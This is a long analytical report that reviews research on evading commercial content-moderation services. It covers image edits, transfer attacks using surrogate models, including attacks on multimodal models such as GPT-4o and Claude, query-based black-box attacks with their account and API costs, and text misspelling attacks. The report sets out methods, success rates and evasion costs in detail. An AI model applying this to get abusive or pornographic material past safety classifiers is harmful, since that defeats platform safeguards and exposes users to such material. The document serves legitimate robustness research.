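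In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) at Google and DeepMind checked that most of their edited images were still recognisable. They created 22 drastic edits, such as overlaying icons or blending in a second photograph. For each edit, they searched for the settings that hurt a strong classifier most, then looked at 50 example images. If more than two were unrecognisable, they chose milder settings. They say the edits resemble those they have seen people use against Google's own image-policy classifiers, and that such manipulation happens daily and on a large scale. Their pictures were of everyday objects, but the check would be easy to copy. If Alecci and colleagues had looked at 50 images at each similarity level, we would know whether 0.6 was a reasonable limit.

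The human evidence therefore supports the greyscale and colour inversion results fairly well. The same is probably true for the channel swap, since it leaves every outline in place. The human evidence supports the noise results at a similarity of 0.6 only loosely.

Alecci and colleagues also ran tests that didn't limit how much an edited image could differ from the original. They made each edit stronger and counted a success if the image passed OpenAI's service at any tested strength. Salt-and-pepper noise succeeded on 99.56 percent of the flagged pornographic images, and the two blurs on 85.96 and 89.14 percent. Some of those images must have been badly degraded. For both kinds of noise, half of the images that ever passed did so by about 40 percent of the maximum strength. But that figure doesn't show how degraded the images were, because the researchers chose the maximum, and the same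 edits would have been at 20 percent if they had doubled it.

### Whether the services have improved since 2019

Greyscale is the only edit for which the 2019 and 2026 studies can be compared reasonably closely, because it has no adjustable strength and both studies tested it on pornographic images with Amazon and Google. Amazon's rate fell from 11 percent in the 2019 study to 1.77 percent in the 2026 study, and Google's fell from 4 to 1.12 percent.

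Both services may well have improved. Li and colleagues told the providers about the weaknesses they had found and say the responses were positive, and AWS has since replaced its image model. But the comparison is weak evidence of improvement. The 2019 rates come from about nine images for Amazon and four for Google, so two fewer successes would have halved Google's rate. Li and colleagues also picked their pictures by hand from image searches and shrank them, while Alecci and colleagues drew a random sample from a research collection. If the newer sample contains more blatant pornography, the rates would have fallen even if the models hadn't changed.

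Outsiders can't easily check what has changed in the meantime. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the same authors that computer vision providers don't adequately tell developers how their services change. The 2026 study left out Baidu, Alibaba and Azure, which had the highest greyscale rate in 2019, and the 2019 study didn't include OpenAI, so the two studies can't be compared on these providers.

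The noise results from 2019 and 2026 can't be compared directly because the studies used different kinds of noise and set its strength differently. In 2019, Gaussian noise got about half of the flagged pornographic images past Amazon and Google. In 2026, salt-and-pepper noise got 46 percent past Amazon and 32 percent past Google. The 2026 researchers set the noise's strength by a similarity score, which the earlier study hadn't used for that purpose.

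## Whether attacks work when the model is unknown

An attacker who can't see inside a provider's model can build a transfer attack using a surrogate model. In laboratory tests, success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100 percent, depending largely on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Most of the experiments, including most of those on commercial services, tested general image labelling, so they provide only indirect evidence about moderation.

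### Why a change built on one model can fool another

Two companies that train models to detect nudity will use different photographs and probably different designs. Because the models do the same task, though, both will probably learn to respond to some of the same features, such as large areas of skin or the outline of a body, and so have roughly similar boundaries between safe and unsafe pictures. A change that pushes a picture across one model's boundary then has a fair chance of pushing it across the other's.

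A very simplified model shows how much similarity an attack needs. Suppose each detector multiplies every one of a picture's $n$ pixel values by a weight of either $+m$ or $-m$, adds up the results, and calls the picture unsafe if the total is above a limit. The attacker knows the surrogate's weights, so they lower each pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount $\epsilon$ and raise each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The surrogate's score falls by $\epsilon mn$. On the hidden model, a changed pixel helps the attacker only if its weight has the same sign in both models. If the signs agree for a share $a$ of the pixels, the hidden model's score falls by

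$$\epsilon m\,[an-(1-a)n]=\epsilon mn(2a-1)$$

With 60 percent agreement, the hidden model's score falls a fifth as far as the surrogate's. That may still be enough, because small effects add up across the hundreds of thousands of pixels in a photograph. With 50 percent agreement, the level expected by chance, the attack has no effect.

### What weakens the effect

In a 2023 study, Alecci, Conti and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker's surrogate is a poor match for the target model. They trained 72 classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google, and used three network designs and four class balances, from an even split to 20/80. They then built seven kinds of optimised attack on every model and tried them on every model for the same task.

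Whether the surrogate and the target had the same design made the biggest difference. When the designs differed, most attacks almost always failed, even though the researchers allowed a lot of visible damage to the images (an average SSIM of only 0.4). The best attack, the only one of the seven built to transfer, fooled the men-and-women classifiers nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of match and mismatch, apparently the four in which the designs matched.

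A larger comparison shows the same effect with the training data held constant. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, built attacks on one network and tried them on others trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A standard attack that alters the picture over many small steps fooled the most similar networks 73 to 80 percent of the time, but a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 21 percent of the time. (The transformer got about 5 percent of the pictures wrong before any attack.)

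Differences in training pictures mattered less in the 2023 study. Success rates for cats and dogs were almost the same whichever search engine supplied the surrogate's pictures. For men and women, attacks worked better on the models trained on Google's pictures, but those models were also less accurate. Across all three tasks, attacks transferred best where the models were least accurate.

The results on class balance are more worrying for moderation. When the target model had been trained on a 20/80 mix, it was easy to disguise a picture from the rare class as one from the common class, whatever the surrogate's own balance, and very hard to do the reverse. Harmful pictures are presumably rare among ordinary uploads, so a detector trained on a natural mix could be most vulnerable to attacks that disguise harmful pictures as harmless ones. Providers can correct for this by adding harmful examples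 to the training data, but outsiders can't see whether they have.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 240 models, most of them also trained on altered pictures as a defence. The attacks were often weak. Two of the seven optimised attacks had success rates below 5 percent in 24 percent of their tests.

The defence made models easier to fool in 20.53 percent of the tests. Two kinds of mismatch in which both design and class balance differed accounted for 32 and 28.7 percent of these failures, though each kind made up a quarter of the model pairs. The paper describes these shares as the highest failure rates. If every pair counted equally, the defence made models easier to fool in about 25 percent of tests when designs differed and about 12 percent when they matched. Most of these failures involved attacks that had fooled the undefended model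 at most a fifth of the time, so an increase from 2 to 3 percent could count as a failure.

The attacker also doesn't know whether the target has this defence, and studies disagree about which surrogate to use. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that defended surrogates worked better against both kinds of target.

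Most attacks still succeeded more than 95 percent of the time when Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of simple image processing, such as reducing the number of colours, which a provider might use to destroy the carefully arranged pattern in an upload. Rates this high suggest that the processed pictures went to a model with the surrogate's own design, so the test measures the effect of processing without the other mismatches an attacker would face against an unknown model. The researchers note that processing works better against the much smaller changes that white-box attackers can use.

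An attacker also can't tell from an average success rate which pictures will get through. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that reliably predicting whether a particular altered image will fool an unseen model is nearly impossible. A platform may flag the attacker's query each time a guess is wrong.

### Tests on commercial image services

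Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that transfer attacks could work on classifiers hosted by cloud companies. They trained surrogate models on the hosted classifiers' answers. In the same year, Liu and colleagues tried transfer attacks on Clarifai's image-recognition service. They found that attacks meant to cause any error transferred fairly easily, but attacks meant to cause a particular error almost never transferred from a single surrogate, so they proposed attacking several surrogates at once. A team at Baidu later claimed a success rate of over 90 percent on commercial image classifiers with two queries per image. Two queries are too few to search for an attack on the target itself, so the team must have developed the attack almost entirely on the surrogate. None of these studies tested moderation.

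A much larger test makes the 90 percent figure look less typical. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the general labelling services of Google, AWS, Baidu and Alibaba. They altered each of 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes in 180 ways, using different combinations of surrogate design, training method and attack, for a total of 36,000 altered images. They did the same with 200 portraits to test gender classification, which Google didn't offer.

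Deciding what counted as success was harder than in a laboratory, because these services return many labels from vocabularies that don't match ImageNet's. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7 percent confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7 and "Baseball" with 78.9. A rule that looked only at the top label would call this a mistake. The researchers instead went through each service's answers to the original pictures and listed the acceptable labels $M_c$ for each class $c$. If the service returns a set $P$ of labels $l$ with scores $s$, then

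$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l,s)\in P \text{ has } s>\sigma \text{ and } l\in M_c$$

The threshold $\sigma$ was 50 percent for Google and AWS and 10 percent for Baidu and Alibaba, which tend to give lower scores. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label scored above the threshold. The researchers also counted how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The first two columns below are averages over most of the combinations, so they show roughly what an inexperienced attacker could expect from a method chosen at random.

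| Service | Original object missed | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Original object missed after random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

These rates are shares of all the altered pictures sent, so they include photographs that the service would have mislabelled even without the alteration, which the attack success rate defined earlier leaves out. But some lists of acceptable labels were generous ("sports" for a baseball, for instance), which would make the measured rates too low. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because the figures depend on the ten classes and the thresholds.

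The last column is the strongest evidence against surrogates being the key to these attacks. The researchers shifted every colour value up or down at random by the same amount, and used the surrogate only to pick a pattern that fooled it. This noise beat the average optimised attack on all four services. The comparison somewhat favours the noise, because some of the optimised attacks try to keep their changes as small as possible. But in the simplified model above, random changes would have no effect on average, so at least some of the success on real services must come from simply damaging the picture. Among the optimised attacks, too, the overall size of the change strongly predicted success, with a correlation above 0.8. The changes were large enough that people could sometimes see mild noise.

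Several laboratory findings failed to hold on the commercial services:

- Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. On the object task, depth made no clear difference in one family of networks, and in another a medium depth did best.
- Another study had found that attacks built on one family of designs, VGG, transferred well while most others hardly transferred at all. Mao and colleagues found no best family.
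- Attacks were supposed to transfer better when the surrogate was wrong by a wider margin. The usual measure of that margin, taken from the network's raw outputs, was a poor guide, although a version based on its final probabilities did predict success.

The claim that particular errors almost never transfer was only partly right. The services returned the surrogate's wrong label in 3 to 10 percent of cases, but the test was lenient because a case counted even if the service also returned the correct label.

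Attacks that change the picture in a single step did transfer better than those that refine it over many steps, as laboratory work had found. A likely reason is that the first step follows a broad direction that many models share, while later steps exploit quirks of the surrogate model used to build the attack.

It is unclear what makes a good surrogate model. Pretraining the surrogate on a large dataset made it about 5 percent more accurate, and presumably more like the commercial models. In object classification, this made attacks slightly worse at causing an error of any kind but slightly better at causing a specific error. In gender classification, it improved attacks throughout.

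The gender test may be the closest to moderation, because both involve a choice between two answers. Its success rates were lower, ranging from 2.8 percent on AWS for pictures of women to 11.7 percent on Baidu for pictures of men. If moderation rates were similar, the user in the earlier example would post at most one or two pictures on average before losing the account after ten flagged uploads. But probably few people try hard to fool gender classifiers, unlike moderation detectors, so it would be unwise to apply these rates directly to moderation.

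A newer study by Zhao and colleagues got much higher success rates on Google's general labelling service than Mao and colleagues did, even though it allowed smaller changes to each colour value. Zhao and colleagues tried 23 published transfer attacks with 100 images each, and the success rates ranged from 59 to 94 percent. An older standard attack, included for comparison, reached 55 percent. In Mao and colleagues' study, that same attack did about as well as the average method, which succeeded against Google 23 percent of the time.

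Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label, so a photograph that went from "baseball" to "sports" would have counted as a success. This rule is too loose for moderation, because a violent picture that moved from one unsafe label to another would still be blocked. Mao and colleagues' rule is closer to what an evader has to do, which is to remove every label that would cause a block.

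The ranking of the attacks is also rough. With 100 images, a rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and most of the 23 attacks scored between 59 and 68 percent. Attacks that train a second network to generate the changes did clearly better, and four of them scored from 80 to 94 percent. Their changes were also the easiest to see, according to ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of altered pictures. The students judged only visual quality, not whether people could still understand the pictures.

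### Commercial multimodal models

Recent attacks on general-purpose models that take both pictures and text, such as the GPT-4o model behind OpenAI's moderation service, have changed the evidence on transfer. These attacks try to make the model describe a scene the attacker has chosen, the kind of specific error that Liu and colleagues had found hard to transfer.

The surrogates are public encoders such as CLIP. An encoder turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to pictures and captions that mean similar things. The attacker makes small changes to one picture until its numbers resemble those of a chosen target picture. If the hidden model represents pictures in a similar way, it will describe the target scene while people still see the original.

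*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) showed that attacks developed on surrogate models can work on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1 percent on ten commercial models, compared with 44.0 percent for the 2025 method using the same surrogates. The newer attack's success rate was 77.2 percent on GPT-5.4, 81.6 percent on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 percent on Gemini 3.1.

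A newer version of a model isn't necessarily harder to attack. The method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2 percent of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7.

These rates are hard to reconcile with results for the small classifiers of 2023, where a different design was usually enough to stop an attack. Nie and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Earlier attacks matched pictures only at the encoder's final layer, but when they compared encoders with two openly available multimodal models, they found some of the closest similarities between slightly earlier layers. Their attack uses several of these late layers together. Models with different designs may therefore represent pictures more similarly than one would expect from their final outputs. If so, hiding a model's design protects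 it less than it appeared to in the older experiments.

Nie and colleagues also report that their attack got unsafe images past content moderation, and theirs is the only one of these transfer studies that bears directly on moderation. However, the 77.1 percent figure measures how often a model described the target scene, so it can't be used as an evasion rate. A description could mention both a street market and the weapon in the original picture, and a moderation model needs to notice only the weapon. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for moderation also trains it specifically to look for such things. But the evader has one advantage over the researchers, because any harmless scene will do as the target.

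Nie and colleagues found that letting the model reason for longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack's effects stronger. This may be because the model reasons from its own encoding of the picture, which the attack changes before any reasoning starts.

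## How many queries an attack needs and what they cost

An attacker who can't rely on a surrogate can query the hidden model itself and adjust the picture after each result. Early attacks of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries per picture, and some later ones need a few hundred. A few hundred queries cost less than a dollar through the attacker's own API account, but an attacker who sends them as uploads to a platform could lose many accounts.

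### How an attack learns from repeated answers

Suppose a service gives a picture a nudity score of 0.930. The attacker adds a faint random pattern and the score rises to 0.931, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and it falls to 0.929. The pattern evidently pushes the score up, so its opposite should push it down. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, combined the results for many such patterns:

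$$g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $F$ is the score, $x$ is the picture, $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the random patterns, and $\sigma$ is a small number that keeps them faint. Each pattern counts in proportion to how much it moved the score. The result $g$ approximates the gradient, which a white-box attacker could calculate directly. The attacker shifts the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats.

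Random patterns save queries because each one tests every pixel at once. Testing the colour values one at a time would take 536,406 queries for a single estimate on a 299-by-299-pixel picture.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a score-based attack that needs no gradient estimate. The attack picks a pattern at random from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image and subtracting it, and keeps a change that moves the returned scores toward the attacker's goal. Guo and colleagues say it takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and they demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision, Google's general image-analysis service.

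*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work on large photographs. Like the method outlined earlier, it starts from a heavily altered image, which can be pure noise, and works back towards the original. At each step it also makes a small random move sideways, along the boundary where the label flips. If far fewer than half of these moves succeed, it takes smaller steps.

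Ilyas and colleagues estimated a rough score from labels alone. They sent many slightly noisy copies of a picture and recorded how the model labelled them. A picture well inside the region the attacker wants keeps its label in nearly every copy, while one near the edge often loses it. The drawback is that each score takes dozens of queries.

### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

A query count is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack changed the image. Debenedetti and colleagues say the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and Li and colleagues cite about 1.2 million for one research model. But when Debenedetti and colleagues ran the attack and allowed a larger change, equivalent to altering each colour value by about 7 on a scale from 0 to 255, it needed a median of only 4,555 queries. HopSkipJump, a later decision-based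 attack, needed 1,752 queries for the same size of change.

The kind of feedback matters even more. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a research model with three levels of access, and tried to make it return a particular wrong label:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

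With the last score hidden, the attack needed about 54 times as many queries. Attacks on moderation services probably need fewer queries than these counts, because any harmless label will do.

The same researchers also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with an unknown list of labels, label a photograph of skiers as a dog. However, they showed only one example, allowed twice as large a change to the image as on the research model, and didn't say how many queries it took. Brendel and colleagues had also tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities, but neither test involved moderation.

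Li and colleagues did attack moderation services, in the 2019 study whose simple edits an earlier section covered. They used two attacks that learn from repeated answers, and both began by using a separate model to find the person in the picture. The local search changes a few of the person's pixels at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score most. The boundary-type attack paints over the whole person in the average background colour, then restores the pixels in batches for as long as the service still passes the picture. The results for pornographic images were:

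| Service | Local search: success rate | Local search: median queries | Boundary-type: success rate | Boundary-type: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 54% | 50 | 80% | 990 |
| Baidu | 34% | 350 | 46% | 1,710 |
| Alibaba | 19% | 618 | 36% | 240 |
| Google | Not tested | Not tested | 78% | 660 |

(The local search needs numerical scores, and Google's service returned only words.)

The medians count only the pictures that got through, so they leave out the queries used on failures. The local search stopped after roughly 1,500 queries on a picture. If every failed picture reached that limit, the attacker needed about 1,300 queries per success on Azure, 3,300 on Baidu and 7,000 on Alibaba, including those used on failures. These totals are rough because they add a median to an average, but they reflect the queries an attack needs better than the medians of 50, 350 and 618.

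An attacker who doesn't mind which picture gets through could use far fewer queries per success by giving up early. On Azure, the median of 50 was also the minimum, so at least half of the successes took just 50 queries. An attacker who stopped after 50 queries on each picture would succeed with at least 27 percent of them, using at most about 185 queries per success.

The drop from 100,000 queries to a few hundred is partly due to easier conditions. Li and colleagues' boundary-type attack uses scores to choose which pixels to restore, while the original Boundary Attack had only labels. Their attack also counted as successful with up to a fifth of the pixels still unrestored, and the pictures were small. Still, the study shows that hundreds of queries were enough to get many pornographic images past real moderation services in 2019.

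Combining queries with surrogate models can reduce the number of queries much further. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models against Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label of 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. An earlier method needed 8. But the attack targeted the general labelling service, and any change of top label counted as a success, the same loose rule that inflated some of the transfer results.

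### Why so many queries are flagged

On a platform, the total matters less than how many of the queries the model flags. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ is the base cost of each one, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number flagged, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the cost of being flagged. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that being flagged costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary upload.

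In tests of five decision-based attacks on a research model, where the label the attacker wanted to avoid counted as a flag, between 50 and 84 percent of the queries were flagged. The Boundary Attack had the highest share. So many queries are flagged because the attacks need to find exactly where the label flips, and the quickest way to do that is to test both sides. On a line of 255 steps from a safe image to the original, a binary search tests the middle, discards the half that can't contain the flip, and repeats. It finds the flip in about 8 queries, and about 4 of them are flagged. Attacks that test random changes around a point on the boundary have the same problem, because about half of the changes land on the flagged side.

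Score-based attacks are worse still. They usually start from the original harmful picture, so the model flags every query until the attack succeeds.

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flags by searching only from the safe side. On the same line of 255 steps, an attacker can move one step at a time and stop at the first flag. This takes up to 255 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 16 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back 16 steps and move one at a time. That takes about 32 queries at most, two of them flagged.

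### The test on a commercial detector

They then tried this idea on an unnamed commercial detector of sexual images. They used 200 images to compare RayS, a standard decision-based attack, with their own version of it. The detector rated each image from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain adult content, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag.

| Attack | Flagged queries (median) | All queries |
|---|---|---|
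| Standard RayS | 172 | 225 |
| Version designed to avoid flags | 79 | 311 |

Both figures are for attacks that change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers say this change is noticeable but leaves the sexual content intact. RayS changes nearly every colour value by the full amount, so the PSNR is about 18, just below the range of 20 to 40 that Li and colleagues considered acceptable. On research models, the new version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries for a change a quarter as large.

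The researchers suspect that the commercial detector was harder to evade because it accepts only ordinary image files, which store colour values as whole numbers. In the laboratory, an attack can measure an improvement of a tiny fraction of a step towards the original image and build on it. With whole numbers, the smallest detectable improvement is one full step, so the attack often can't distinguish a slightly better direction from a useless one. Any attack on a real service has this problem, and query counts from laboratory tests that ignore it are probably too low.

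The choice of images may have made the test easier than real evasion. To avoid collecting new sexual material, the researchers used the ImageNet images that another detector had rated as sexual with the highest confidence. ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs, so these images were presumably milder than ordinary pornography, and the detector under attack may have flagged them with less confidence. Still, 200 images is a large sample for this kind of research. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the few earlier decision-based attacks on commercial systems had used three to five.

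### What the flags cost in accounts

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, assume that a platform bans an account after ten violations. At that rate, a standard attack with half of its queries flagged would lose an account on X, formerly Twitter, after about 20 posts. The commercial test gives

$$\frac{79}{10}=7.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{172}{10}=17.2$$

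so an attacker would use up about 8 accounts with the new version, or 18 with standard RayS, to post a single picture. Debenedetti and colleagues get 12 and 25 accounts, because they allow only seven violations each. But seven is where Meta's rules impose a one-day restriction, and ten brings a 30-day one, so a patient attacker could wait instead of opening a new account.

Simple edits draw far fewer flags than this. An edit that works on a share $s$ of pictures draws an average of $(1-s)/s$ flags for each picture that gets through, which equals 79 when $s$ is 1.25 percent. The grey filter's success rate was higher than that against OpenAI's service, at 4.17 percent, and slightly lower against Google's, at 1.12 percent. Salt-and-pepper noise that works 30 percent of the time draws about 2.3 flags per picture. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors and pictures differed, but the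 gap is large enough to suggest that most evaders have little use for optimised attacks on a platform. The exception is someone who needs one particular picture to get through, since an edit that fails on that picture is no help.

Large numbers of unflagged queries can also take many accounts or a long time. Salmani and colleagues point out that another of Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks, a modified HopSkipJump, makes around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. X allows 2,400 posts a day, so the million unflagged ones would take more than a year on one account, or about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at every daily limit. The modified RayS doesn't have this problem because it made only 232 unflagged queries per picture.

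Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that take both costs into account. Their search tests a point nearer the safe side when flagged queries cost more, and becomes an ordinary binary search when all queries cost the same. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as theirs. The attacks also test random changes around a point slightly inside the safe region, so that fewer are flagged, and give the flagged answers more weight to compensate. The improvements reached 40 percent in some settings, but Salmani and colleagues tested the attacks only on research models, which don't have the whole-number problem unless researchers impose it.

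### What the same queries cost on the API

An attacker with their own API account pays in money instead, and flagged queries cost no more than others. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* sets the price at $0.001 per image for the first million in a month, then $0.0008 for the next four million. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* gives SafeSearch free for the first 1,000 images a month and charges $1.50 per thousand after that. These are the same basic rates that Li and colleagues listed in 2019. Without the free allowances, the attacks above would cost:

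| Queries | Source of the figure | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Standard RayS on the commercial detector | $0.23 | $0.34 |
| 311 | RayS designed to avoid flags | $0.31 | $0.47 |
| 1,710 | Highest median in Li and colleagues' table | $1.71 | $2.57 |
| 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues, with all scores | $11.55 | $17.33 |
| 100,000 | Original Boundary Attack | $100 | $150 |
| 2.7 million | Ilyas and colleagues, top label only | $2,360 | $4,050 |

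The researchers didn't run most of these attacks on these two services, so the figures show only what the same number of queries would cost there. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so the only limit is how fast it accepts queries. At AWS's rate, the roughly 600,000 queries that Alecci and colleagues sent would have cost about $600.

The expense can still discourage researchers, who need to test hundreds of pictures for a reliable result. Li and colleagues didn't run either of their repeated-query attacks on AWS because its free allowance, then 5,000 queries a month, was too small. The allowance is now 1,000 a month for the first year, although new customers can also get up to $200 in credits. Someone with a single picture to post could run the 311-query attack three times with 1,000 queries.

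The version of the attack designed to avoid flags is far better on a platform, where it uses up 8 accounts instead of 18, but the standard version is better on the API, where it needs 225 queries instead of 311. Both versions are much cheaper on the API. At Google's price, the flag-avoiding version's 311 queries cost 47 cents, so it would be cheaper on the platform only if the 8 accounts cost less than 6 cents each.

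### When practising on the API works

Flagged queries therefore protect a platform mainly when the attacker can't buy access to the same detector. An attacker who can buy access can test images there, and the platform may see only the finished one unless the provider notices the testing.

The attacker must first find out which API the platform uses, and the platform must send that API the picture more or less as uploaded. Many websites shrink or compress images, so a picture that passes on the attacker's account may fail after the platform has processed it. Li and colleagues found that saving altered pictures as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, weakened their attacks somewhat, so they used a format that keeps every pixel.

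A different threshold is a weaker obstacle. Decision-based attacks stop just past the boundary, so a picture tuned to pass at a threshold of 0.5 will probably be blocked by a platform that uses 0.4. But if the API returns scores, the attacker can keep changing the picture until its score is well below any threshold the platform is likely to use. This takes more queries, at a tenth of a cent each on AWS, and may require a more visible change. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless pictures, which limits how low a platform can set it.

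When a platform uses a private model it trained itself, attackers cannot practise on the real detector before posting. They have to test on the platform, losing perhaps 8 accounts per picture, or rely on a surrogate model.

Smaller companies can get part of this protection without building a detector. AWS lets customers adjust its moderation model by training an add-on, called an adapter, on as few as 20 of their own labelled pictures. AWS says 90 percent of adapters train in less than an hour. An attacker with an ordinary account would see the standard model's answers, not the adjusted model's. However, the standard model would be an unusually good surrogate because the adapter is built on top of it. None of the studies discussed here measured how often an attack on the standard model also fools an adjusted one, so it isn't clear how much an adapter would help.

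## Whether rewritten text gets past moderation services

Anyone who can type can rewrite a message, and rewritten text has got past commercial services and general-purpose language models in tests since 2017. The measured success rates run from a few percent for automatic misspellings to over 95 percent for messages that people notice and models miss.

### How changing text differs from changing pixels

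An attacker can shift thousands of colour values in an image by amounts too small to see, and the small effects add up. Text can't be changed this gradually, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and readers can usually see it. An attacker therefore has to choose among discrete edits.

As with pictures, an edit to text succeeds only if people still understand the message. Measures of the distance between the original and edited versions are even less useful for judging this in text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

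The edits fall into five broad families:

- **Misspelling** swaps, repeats or separates letters. A model with a fixed vocabulary may treat a misspelled insult as an unknown word, though readers still recognise it.
- **Look-alike characters** replace a letter with a similar one, for instance from another alphabet. The word looks the same to a reader, but the computer receives different character codes.
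- **Added harmless words** leave the insult alone and surround it with friendly text. If a model in effect averages over words, a hateful word counts for a fifth of a five-word message but only a fiftieth of a fifty-word one.
- **Coded language** replaces the message with hints, metaphors or slang, so there may be no suspicious word to find.
- **Text inside an image** forces the model to read the words before it can judge them.

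### Early attacks and later tests

In February 2017, soon after Jigsaw launched Perspective, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine rude sentences from the service's demonstration website by misspelling the insulting words or putting spaces or punctuation between the letters (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 percent to between 2 and 20 percent. When they instead negated the original sentences, which made most of them harmless, the scores stayed between 65 and 84 percent. Perspective was evidently responding more to the insulting words than to the sentences' meaning.

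Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tried different edits until the score dropped, and they found Perspective "somewhat robust" to random misspellings. Their nine successes out of nine therefore show that a persistent person could find a working edit, but most typos may not have worked. An edit to a word that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an attacker could reuse it.

A year later, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested seven research models against misspellings, changes to the spaces between words, and added harmless words. Combining two of these edits completely broke the models that read whole words, severely weakened those that read individual characters, and made Perspective significantly less accurate.

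Unfamiliar spellings can work because a model may have learned to associate unknown words with harmless text, as one of the seven models had. It classed 89 percent of a set of offensive but not hateful tweets as harmless because more than 40 percent of the words in the average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, not because it could tell offensive text from hateful text. Gröndahl and colleagues also found the opposite error in Perspective, where adding a common swear word to "I love you" raised the toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

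TextBugger, an attack published in 2019 and tried on several commercial services, automates the search for edits that get a text past moderation. It finds the words that contribute most to the score, then misspells them or replaces them with similar words. Yang, Malloy and colleagues ran it against current services with 249 short harmful texts in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026). Between 17 and 33 percent of the edited texts passed, but these figures include texts that the services would have missed anyway.

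The effect of the edits must have been much smaller. The detection rates in the paper imply that 138 of the 249 texts were insults, and that OpenAI's service missed 31 of them before any edit. If those 31 still passed afterwards, the edits got at most 16 of the other 218 texts through, for an attack success rate of about 7 percent. The same calculation for the other services gives:

| Service | Texts that passed after TextBugger, out of 249 | Insults missed before any edit | Highest possible attack success rate |
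|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 82 | 54 | 14% |
| Perspective | 81 | 53 | 14% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 47 | 31 | 7% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 42 | 30 | 5% |

Comprehend is AWS's text-analysis service. The last column would be even lower if the services had also missed texts in other categories before the edits. Automatic misspelling therefore seems a fairly weak attack on current services, although a person who keeps trying by hand might do better.

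There is less evidence on whether Perspective fixed the particular weakness from 2017. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that the service had improved "in leaps and bounds", but it looked at comments that Perspective wrongly flagged for mentioning race, religion or gender. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested Perspective after a later update on a new set of difficult examples and still found "troubling shortcomings" with several kinds of toxic language. We can't tell from either result how the nine sentences would score now.

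### What the services miss without an attack

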